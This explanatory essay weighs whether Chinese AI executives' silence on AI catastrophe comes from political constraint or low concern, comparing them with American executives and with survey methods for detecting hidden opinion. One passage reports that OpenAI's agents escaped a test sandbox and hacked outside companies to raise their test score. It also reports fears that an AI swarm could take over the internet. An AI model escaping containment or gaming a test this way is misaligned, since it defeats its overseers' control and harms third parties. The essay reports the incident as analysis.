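# Why Chinese AI executives say little about AI catastrophe: political constraint or low concern

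## Who has been quiet, and about what?

Chinese companies build some of the most capable AI models, but their executives seldom say in public that such systems could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. The heads of the main American companies often say so. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay that the leading developers must slow down, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him within days. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed this rare agreement among rivals to a wish to keep their hold on the market. Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists mostly reacted with indifference, Lin reported in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (2026), and the loud replies came from state media and nationalist commentators.

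Observers disagree about why Chinese AI executives say so little about AI catastrophe. The executives may be afraid to speak, busy with products and customers, or unconvinced that the danger is real or near, and all three can be true of the same person.

### The companies and the people who speak for them

Nine companies account for most of the Chinese record. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei are large groups that build AI alongside older businesses. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are younger firms whose business is AI models.

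| Company | Known for | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Low-priced models with published parameters; sister firm of the hedge fund High-Flyer Quant | Liang Wenfeng, founder |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing; the Qwen models | Eddie Wu, chief executive |
| Tencent | The WeChat app; the Hunyuan models | Pony Ma, co-founder |
| ByteDance | TikTok; the chatbot Doubao and the video generator Seedance | Zhang Yiming, founder; Liang Rubo, chief executive |
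| Baidu | Web search; the Ernie models | Robin Li, co-founder |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment and AI chips; the Pangu models | Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), rotating chairman |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | The GLM models | Zhang Peng, chief executive; Tang Jie, chief scientist |
| Moonshot AI | The Kimi models | Yang Zhilin, founder |
| MiniMax | Chatbots and video generation | Yan Junjie, founder |

Some of these people hardly speak in public about anything. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is the clearest case. According to Feng's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026), only a couple of photographs of him circulate online. *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), a table in which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute tracks what AI companies say about extreme risks, records that Beijing told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without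 approval. The company sent the researcher Chen Deli to a government-organised conference in November 2025, which was its first public appearance in almost a year, according to Reuters' *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025). Pony Ma and Zhang Yiming, who stepped down as ByteDance's chief executive in 2021, also keep largely out of public view.

Silence about catastrophe means little by itself when an executive rarely speaks publicly about anything. It is more informative when it comes from leaders who speak regularly. Eric Xu takes reporters' questions at Huawei's annual conference, and managers of listed companies answer investors on earnings calls. If they talk at length about where AI is going but leave out catastrophe, the omission needs explaining.

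A transcript of a closed-door meeting that Liang held with investors in May 2026 partly makes up for his lack of a public record. It spread across Chinese social media in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, but an institution that invested in the company vouched for it to National Business Daily (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*). During the meeting, which lasted three hours and 44 minutes, Liang repeatedly spoke of "restraint", by which he meant keeping prices modest and models open, not holding back capabilities. He thought that a company that tried to keep AI's profits to itself would be left behind by history. Executives have reason not to voice fears about their product to investors, so the transcript reveals more about his ambitions than his worries.

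### Catastrophe, AGI and *anquan*

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over events. It can come from misuse, when people use AI to do harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or making biological or chemical weapons. It can also come from loss of control, when AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct or stop. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) notes that Americans often conflate the two under the word "doom". Musk has put the risk of extinction as high as 20%, and Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go very badly.

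Misuse resembles crimes that police and regulators already handle, and an executive can discuss it in terms of filters and user accounts. But an executive who talks about loss of control is suggesting that the company's own product may be dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI developers, uses a wider definition. It counts "societal-scale disruption" as a catastrophic outcome, so a warning of mass unemployment could qualify, though it would not under the narrower definition. A few of the gloomier Chinese statements meet only the wider one.

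Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Much of the American worry is about AGI leading to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

Chinese companies use the same vocabulary, though by AGI they often mean AI good enough to do people's jobs. A firm can pursue that goal without holding any view about extinction. Analysts disagree about how much more the companies have in mind. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and that other Chinese labs discuss self-improvement on earnings calls. He acknowledged that he is an outlier in taking these ambitions so seriously. Zilan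 Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, also quoted by Thompson, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come from robotics and contact with the physical world, while Americans picture software rapidly rewriting itself.

Liang's remarks to investors contain both ideas. He described progress as a staircase, going from models that reason step by step to agents that carry out tasks, and then to models that keep learning. After that he expected a "singularity", at which a model can do almost everything people can and develops its own next version. American executives tend to warn of danger when they describe this stage. In 李 and 温's condensed version of the passage, Liang went on to describe robots that do the housework and look after the elderly.

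Translation adds another difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and in official use it also covers political and social stability. For instance, DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on "basic security requirements" for generative AI services. The Future of Life Institute describes its contents as "safety requirements" for training data and models, and says the standard does not mention the risks of frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.

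Officials use the broad sense too. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chen was most concerned about deepfakes and influence operations undermining social stability, and then about cyber threats to personal data. He did not mention human extinction. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, by the human rights researcher Wang (2026), goes further and treats ideological control and regime security as central to what Beijing means by AI safety. A Chinese executive who promises *anquan* may therefore mean a chatbot that avoids forbidden political topics, or a network that keeps hackers out. Readers have to judge from context whether the promise also covers systems that might resist being switched off.

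### What they leave out

Chinese executives and their staff do talk about harm. Wang acknowledges that people can raise worries about scams and lost jobs in public debate, especially when they frame them as responsible governance. DeepSeek's head of AI governance spoke about ethical guardrails at an open-source conference in September 2025. At the November conference, Chen Deli said that AI would eventually free people from all work, which would shake society to its core. Compliance is also a common theme. ByteDance, for example, announced temporary limits on videos of real people soon after it released Seedance 2.0.

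Chinese AI executives rarely say that their companies' products, or the successors they are trying to build, could lead to disaster. They also rarely say that AI development should slow down.

Chinese AI executives rarely discuss extreme risks in public, but some have done so. The most systematic evidence covers only three of the nine companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that DeepSeek and its leadership do not discuss these risks, although some of its researchers and policy staff have begun to, and that Alibaba's leaders rarely do so in public. Zhipu's corporate communications do not discuss them either, but its leaders have been less quiet. Zhang Peng signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

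The description of the other six companies rests on work by journalists and analysts, which is less uniform. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of public positions on AI risk, concluded that nobody in China was writing the kind of essay that American lab leaders now publish. An absence of essays is weaker evidence than an absence of remarks, since Chinese executives may prefer other formats. Even so, when pace comes up, their remarks tend to favour speed. Xu told reporters in September 2026 that Chinese developers may need to go faster until they too can feel the risks that Americans describe. He also wanted to balance development with risk management, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Speed up their pace’*.

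The rest of the country is less quiet. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, includes a Chinese warning that AI could in the long term replace humankind and cause its extinction. The Otago Daily Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) covers the state's own planning for loss of control. But not everyone outside the companies leans towards caution. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a laboratory director who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December 2026 that development was "paramount". Any explanation of the executives' silence has to account for why they generally don't mention extinction when scientists in the same country can.

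### The rival explanations

Wang attributes the quiet of China's AI debate to "control, not consent". In Wang's account, the state decides what AI is for, and founders have learned from the fate of others that it is dangerous to look independent. The best-known example is Jack Ma of Alibaba, who disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators. Warning that AI could end in catastrophe would mean questioning a national priority, so a worried executive would self-censor. The constraint reading is that Chinese executives are worried about catastrophe and that politics keeps them from saying so. Wang, however, is writing about public debate in general, including surveillance and jobs, and does not claim to know what founders privately think about extinction.

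Another explanation is that these executives made their careers in a market where catastrophe isn't part of the conversation. Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan compete constantly for users, and AI is their newest way to do it, according to a New York Times article that the Indian newspaper DT Next republished. The government also encourages this commercial focus. Xi Jinping has told the industry to put practical application first, and a government plan called AI+ sets targets for AI adoption across society of above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. People who run companies in such conditions talk about prices, products and customers. Wang Xingxing, who heads the robot maker Unitree, tells interviewers that he builds humanoid robots because it makes money.

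Or the executives may doubt the danger. Some may reject the idea entirely, while others may accept it in principle but think that the danger is distant or that Chinese models are too far behind to show it yet. Xu, for example, suggested that American developers, with far more computing power, may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. The engineers and safety specialists who spoke to Lin knew about existential risk but regarded loss of control as an American problem for now, and were more concerned with catching up. Chorzempa similarly describes Chinese labs as expecting to borrow whatever solutions the Americans find. Doubt and a preoccupation with applications are both versions of the low-concern explanation, that Chinese executives say little about catastrophe because they worry little about it.

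Political constraint and low concern can both explain the silence. The DT Next article describes commercial competition and real public enthusiasm, but it also reports that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes. A founder who is only slightly worried gives up little by keeping quiet, and so never finds out how much the authorities would tolerate. If most founders do this, each hears few warnings from the others and has less reason to become worried. Fear of officials could matter more at some companies, and disbelief in the danger at others.

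### What hangs on the answer

Thompson often hears people who work on AI argue that America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but that it cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't. The claim that China won't is the weakest part of the argument, because many who rely on it admit they know little about China. The silence of Chinese executives makes the claim easy to believe because it looks like indifference, which in turn looks like a refusal to stop.

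If the constraint reading is right, that inference fails, because some heads of Chinese AI companies would already want more caution but lack permission to say so. Letting them speak freely would change little if the low-concern reading is right. Anyone hoping for restraint on both sides would then first have to convince the executives that the danger is real, or rely on Beijing to impose limits the executives consider unnecessary.

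Americans who mistake Chinese executives' fear for indifference may race against people who would have preferred to slow down. Analysts warned of this kind of outcome in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026), saying the contest could take all of humanity "off a cliff". The opposite mistake may lead Americans to count on Chinese allies who do not exist. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to cooperate on AI "guardrails", and Wang cautions American negotiators against taking Beijing's stated priorities for the full range of Chinese concerns.

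## Is it the Chinese executives or the American ones who are unusual?

Few company heads in any industry tell the public that their product might kill everyone, so Chinese executives are not unusual in saying little about catastrophe. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have spoken publicly about this risk, but most other people who run large AI companies, in America or elsewhere, have not.

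### How the American warnings grew

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for people in the field to sign. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed, but few executives of the larger technology companies did. Bill Gates signed, but he had held no formal role at Microsoft since 2020. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was one of the few serving executives from those companies to sign, according to a December 2024 survey of such statements in The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on AI and capitalism.

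Over the next year and a half, even the signers began to sound calmer. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and the only downside he mentioned in his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" was upheaval in the labour market. That October, Amodei published 14,000 words on AI's benefits, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". The Obsolete Newsletter attributed the change to the investors, lawyers and regulators that come with a growing company, but said the two men may really have changed their minds.

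American executives voiced alarm again in 2026. In January, Amodei published a much darker essay that included AI seizing power among the plausible disasters, Semafor reported. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development.

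A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the aim as a company (statement reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

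*More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (Le360, 2026) reports that staff of Meta and Microsoft also signed the appeal. Their chief executives do not talk this way, so an executive's silence does not reliably show what the company's engineers think.

Amodei went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI had started to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's escaped agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued that a slowdown had made little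 sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other three leaders backed Dario Amodei within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz saw no similar moment in China, and Thorbecke reported that officials there dismissed the American alarm as "fearmongering". But such agreement among rivals was extraordinary by American standards too.

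### Everyone else

Outside those four labs, most leaders either dismiss the danger or talk about something else. The older American statements in the table come from The Obsolete Newsletter, and the Zuckerberg and LeCun statements come from Parekh.

| Leader | Date | Public position | Stance on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | "0% chance" of an AI doomsday | Dismisses |
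| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | June 2023 | "Not at all worried" about AGI arriving | Dismisses |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon (chairman) | 2018 | Fear of an AI overlord is "overhyped" | Dismisses |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon (chief executive) | April 2024 | AI's benefits "will astound us all" | Passes over |
| Tim Cook, Apple | June 2023 | Called for regulation when asked about extinction | Passes over |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | August 2026 | The main risk is concentration of power | Passes over |
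| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | By September 2026 | Doom narratives are themselves the harm | Dismisses |
| Arthur Mensch, Mistral (France) | April 2024 | Does not believe in AGI | Dismisses |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank (Japan) | June 2024 | Building superintelligence is his life's purpose | Passes over |
| Naver (South Korea) | 2024 | Company safety framework covers loss of control | Acknowledges on paper |

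Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that train large AI models, is the most vocal sceptic. In August 2026 he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026), but in September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Within days he had also suggested that those sounding the alarm "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026) and called predictions of doom "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026). A slowdown in training would presumably reduce Nvidia's sales, so Huang, like Amodei, has a commercial interest in what he says about the risk.

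Zuckerberg is a better comparison for Chinese executives, because Meta builds its own models and he too says he wants superintelligence. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he said only that nothing the field would produce in the next year came close to posing existential risks. A Chinese executive could have said much the same as he did at the White House in September 2026. He talked there about audits and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

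The evidence from Europe and the rest of Asia is thinner and older. Mensch told the New York Times in April 2024 that talk of AGI was about "creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. Son told SoftBank's shareholders that June that AI 10,000 times smarter than people could arrive within a decade. SoftBank mostly invests in other companies' AI, so Son's enthusiasm is partly an investor's. Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, committed in 2024 to assessing its models for loss of control as well as misuse. We can infer little about its leaders' private fears from a policy document, but the commitment shows that a company can take the subject seriously without its chief executive making speeches about it.

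American leaders sometimes keep quiet about things they believe, too. The Obsolete Newsletter, citing several independent sources, reported that Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill us all and regards superintelligence as the next step in evolution. He has not made this case in public. Commercial motives can also lead executives to discourage warnings without any censor being involved. The newsletter describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg, who did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world, tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings.

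### Why a few labs talk about catastrophe

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were worried about AI before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote his 2015 warning nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei dates his work on AI's dangers to 2016. He and other researchers later left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, and started Anthropic.

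OpenAI and Anthropic drew money and staff from people concerned with global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on such risks, gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. (The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.) Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a heroic story in which one lab brings humanity into a new era, and that most Chinese discussion lacks this "messianic" narrative. People who expect a single machine to bring a new era find it easier to imagine that it could also destroy humanity.

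Talking about danger also helps with hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. This gives a lab a reason to advertise its worries if enough of the researchers it wants to hire share them. It also attracts people who may speak out. Parekh notes that Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for its safety reputation and found its safety effort earnest. But Coxon left in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported.

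When the four leaders called for a slowdown, the American public was also frightened, and congressional elections were 51 days away. Legislators were pleading with the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. American executives who warn of catastrophe are therefore often trying to influence a law that voters are already demanding. Chinese executives do not face that kind of electoral pressure.

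Warning the public is politically risky in America as well. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears about AI, and Huang told him approvingly that he "saw through all of that" (PC Gamer, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as a bogeyman of Trump's movement. Yet Amodei joined Huang and the others at the White House on 29 September to sign a voluntary safety accord. He told reporters that it was only "a start", and two months later he published a longer list of demands, which got a chilly reception outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

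### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Critics have long suspected that the labs talk about extinction because it helps their business. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could appeal to investors. Frightened lawmakers might also pass rules that a rich company can afford to follow and its smaller rivals cannot, which critics call regulatory capture. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing him of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

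American labs have used fear to raise money before. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could match it. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". But that was a fear of China, which companies have more often used to argue against regulation than for it.

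The main objection to the theory that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business is that the leaders of the richest ones, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, mostly dismiss such talk. Google, OpenAI and Meta also fought the 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. An employee of one leading lab told The Obsolete Newsletter that, judging by private conversations with nearly everyone relevant, the founders' concern was usually genuine. The newsletter's author does not claim that this shows everyone was sincere. When a reader objected that Altman could have hyped the danger while OpenAI needed support and dropped it once safety got in the way of profit, the author largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

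This is a good argument against the idea that the fear is invented, but a weaker one against the charge of regulatory capture, since a sincere person can still favour rules that suit their own company. Karpf (2026) takes roughly that view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He thinks Amodei means what he says, but that all his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. The embedded evaluators, for instance, would work beside far better-paid Anthropic staff, and Karpf expects them to end up applying for jobs there. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Altman did postpone OpenAI's stock market listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay is weak evidence of sacrifice.

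Even Anthropic's leaked prospectus included a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported, citing Reuters. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning may reflect legal caution as much as genuine concern.

American executives have reasons to talk about catastrophe regardless of how worried they are. They want to hire researchers who worry about it and to shape laws that Congress may soon pass. A Chinese founder who was as concerned as Amodei but had none of those incentives would probably say less, even without political pressure.

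### What counts as normal?

Silence is weaker evidence of political pressure if executives who are free to speak are often silent too. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten executives under political pressure would keep quiet about catastrophe. If only two in ten free executives kept quiet, silence would be 4.5 times as likely under pressure as without it, which is decent evidence of muzzling. If six in ten did, silence would be only 1.5 times as likely under pressure, which is weak evidence. The table suggests that the second case is closer to the truth for large technology companies.

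Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei look fairly ordinary beside Amazon and Microsoft, which also sell much besides AI and whose leaders talk about it in similar ways. The younger Chinese firms are more puzzling, because the natural counterparts of DeepSeek and Moonshot are OpenAI and Anthropic, which both warn loudly about catastrophe. But Mistral is also a young company built around models, and its chief executive, Mensch, doesn't warn at all. The contrast may have more to do with the few American labs that grew out of a community worried about AI than with anything peculiar to China.

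The narrower range of opinion that Chinese executives express is harder to explain away. American leaders contradict each other in public. Huang, for example, rules out the doomsday that Musk considers a real possibility. Chinese executives rarely predict catastrophe, but they also rarely ridicule the idea as Huang does. Political caution would narrow the range in this way, but so would a business press that seldom asks about catastrophe.

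None of this shows that Chinese executives are free to speak. They may be quiet for the same commercial reasons as quiet American executives and still face punishment if they spoke up. If Jassy started warning about extinction, he would have to answer mainly to Amazon's shareholders, while it is much less clear whom Eddie Wu of Alibaba would have to answer to.

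## How could one tell a constrained executive from an unworried one?

The number of executives who say little about AI catastrophe doesn't show why they say little. A group in which many are worried but afraid to speak can be as quiet as one in which few are worried, as some hypothetical numbers show.

In a hypothetical group of 20 executives at Chinese AI companies, ten are worried about catastrophe. Most of the ten are afraid to say so, and only two would speak in public. One of those two gets an occasion, such as an interviewer's question, so only one of the 20 speaks.

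Now suppose that only two of the 20 executives are worried, but nobody is afraid to speak. If half of those willing to speak again get an occasion, one executive speaks. The first group has five times as many worried executives, but in both groups one person gives a warning and 19 say nothing, so an outsider can't tell which group they are observing.

The expected number of speakers is 20 × *w* × *s* × *o*, where *w* is the share of executives who are worried, *s* is the share of the worried who are willing to speak, and *o* is the share of those who get an occasion. Even if *o* is known, counting speakers gives only the product of *w* and *s*, which is 0.1 in both groups (0.5 × 0.2 and 0.1 × 1). Following 200 executives instead of 20 would give a more precise estimate of that product but would not separate *w* from *s*.

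A change in *s* but not *w* would help tell the two groups apart. If officials made the subject safe enough that every worried executive was willing to speak, the number of speakers would rise from one to five in the first group and stay at one in the second. Evidence that doesn't depend on willingness to speak in public, such as how a company spends its money, would also help.

### How much one statement is worth

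Suppose officials have raised the danger of losing control of AI, and an executive then gives a speech about it. The likelihood ratio measures how much the speech should change an observer's mind. It is the probability that a worried executive would give the speech, divided by the probability that an unworried one would.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that once speech is safe, a worried executive speaks with probability 0.6 and an unworried one with probability 0.2. If the executive speaks, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so an observer who began with even odds that the executive was worried should move to 3 to 1, or 75%. An observer who thought only one executive in ten was worried should move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. If the executive stays silent, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which lowers even odds to 1 to 2, or about 33%.

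An unworried executive might speak about AI risk to please officials or look responsible. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, says it is plausible that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety largely to place themselves in a global class of farsighted technologists. It considers this more likely when an expert's interest is recent and limited. If officials asked for such remarks, the probability that an unworried executive would speak might rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 1.2, and speaking would be almost no evidence of concern.

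A remark is stronger evidence of concern if it goes beyond the official wording or was made before officials took up the subject, because an unworried person has little reason to make such a remark. When several executives speak, an observer cannot simply multiply the likelihood ratios, because the remarks may not be independent. Five speeches that all use a minister's phrases in the week after the minister's essay may be little better as evidence than one.

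The same essay argues that intellectuals have considerable leeway while top-level policy is unsettled, so what they choose to say gives some indication of what they think. Most of the speeches it draws on were in Chinese, many of them to exclusively Chinese audiences, so the speakers were probably not performing for foreigners. This test is useful for executives too, but the three researchers are in a different position, since two run state-backed laboratories and none has to sell a chatbot.

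### What each explanation predicts

The table covers political constraint and the two versions of low concern. Its predictions are tendencies, so a single exception would not refute any of them.

| Evidence | Worried but constrained | Absorbed in products and customers | Doubts the danger, or thinks it far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech after officials raise the subject | Several executives speak up, some going further than officials did | A polite mention, then back to products | Repetition of official phrases, or the view that the problem can wait |
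| Speech abroad or after leaving office | Clearly more worried than at home or in office | Much the same at home and abroad; may change once the person has no product to sell | Much the same, with the doubts stated more bluntly |
| Unpublished safety work | More work on loss of control than the company advertises | Work that customers and regulators ask for | Little on loss of control, or none until models improve |
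| Spending | Money for research on catastrophic risk that brings in no sales | Follows revenue and legal requirements | Small, but rising with model ability if the doubt is only about timing |
| Differences between companies | Quietest where the state has most leverage | Quietest where consumer products dominate | Follow the leaders' own beliefs and how close the company is to the frontier |

The best way to tell political constraint from low concern is to look at a company's unpublished safety work. A company has no public relations reason to do work that it hides, so secret tests for loss of control would be strong evidence of concern. Outsiders seldom see such work and have to rely on leaks, job advertisements, former employees and papers that appear years later. If a company leaks nothing else, the absence of leaks about safety work is only weak evidence that it does none.

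Safety spending is easier to misread. A Chinese company may have a large budget for *anquan* ("safety" or "security") that goes mostly to filtering forbidden political topics. Only spending to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control helps show whether executives worry about catastrophe, and companies rarely report that spending separately.

What executives say abroad is an imperfect test of their concern, for two reasons. An executive in Singapore or Geneva still has a company, and often a family, in China, and so may still be reluctant to speak freely. Foreign hosts may also welcome a warning, which would give an unworried executive a motive to offer one. Retirement removes the motive to please hosts but not always the political constraint, since a retired founder usually keeps shares in the company.

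Closed meetings are an imperfect substitute because anyone in the room could be recording, as the leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors shows. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) found in a survey experiment in Kazakhstan that people express fewer political views when they think they are under surveillance. A careful executive would therefore hold back somewhat even in a closed meeting with investors.

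Speaking may be risky even with official permission. *Reputational Self-Censorship* (Chen, 2021) uses posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, to study people who hold back political views because they fear their fellow citizens rather than the state. A founder who praised an American call for a slowdown might worry more about nationalist commentators, and the customers who read them, than about the police. If executives stayed silent after officials had allowed discussion of the subject, that would count against fear of the state as the explanation, but fear of the public could still explain their silence.

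### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for stating in public a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. The model in Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains when people do this. Each person has a private preference *x*, the position they would take in a secret ballot, and chooses a public preference *y* to maximise

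V(*y* | *x*) = R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*).

R is the reputational gain or loss from being known to hold *y*. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. People misstate their views when the reputational gain outweighs the satisfaction they lose by being dishonest. The model leaves out any hope of changing the outcome, because one voice in a large society makes almost no difference.

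R also depends on what other people say. The more people openly support a position, the more rewarding it is to join them, so each new dissenter makes dissent easier for the next. A small event can therefore set off a sudden change in public opinion even when private opinion has barely moved. Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure, and 16 months later the monarchy fell. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had privately doubted that the Shah could be toppled.

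If Chinese executives are hiding their worries, many warnings should follow in quick succession once a few people have spoken safely. The most worried should speak first, since pretending is hardest for them, so one could infer little from the earliest speakers about how worried the rest are.

The model fits executives imperfectly because everyone in it has to side with either the government or the opposition, whereas an executive can change the subject. Changing the subject is self-censorship, which compromises integrity less than stating a falsehood, so one would expect constrained executives to avoid the topic more often than they deny the danger. Chinese executives rarely ridicule the idea of AI catastrophe, which is consistent with both constraint and indifference.

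People also misstate their views in free countries. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at two American universities, 88% of whom said they had at some point pretended to be more progressive than they were. Since a single instance was enough to count, the figure shows that such pretending is widespread but doesn't measure how often each student did it.

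### Measuring hidden opinion in China

Researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people hold a view they will not admit to. For *Making the List* (2022), Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people in China online between April and June 2018. They asked one randomly chosen group how many of four things they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Another group saw the same list with "the central government" added. Respondents had to say only how many items they trusted, not which ones. Because the groups were otherwise alike, the difference between their average answers estimates the share of people who trust the central government.

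The difference was 0.767, which suggests that 76.7% of respondents trusted the central government. When Nicholson and Huang asked directly, 90.4% said they did, so about 14 people in every 100 seem to have claimed a trust they did not feel.

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) used four list experiments in a web survey and found gaps of 16 to 22 percentage points between direct and indirect answers about support for the regime. Nicholson and Huang report that the version published in 2019 found a gap of 25 points for confidence in the central government. An earlier face-to-face survey by Wenfang Tang found a gap of four points.

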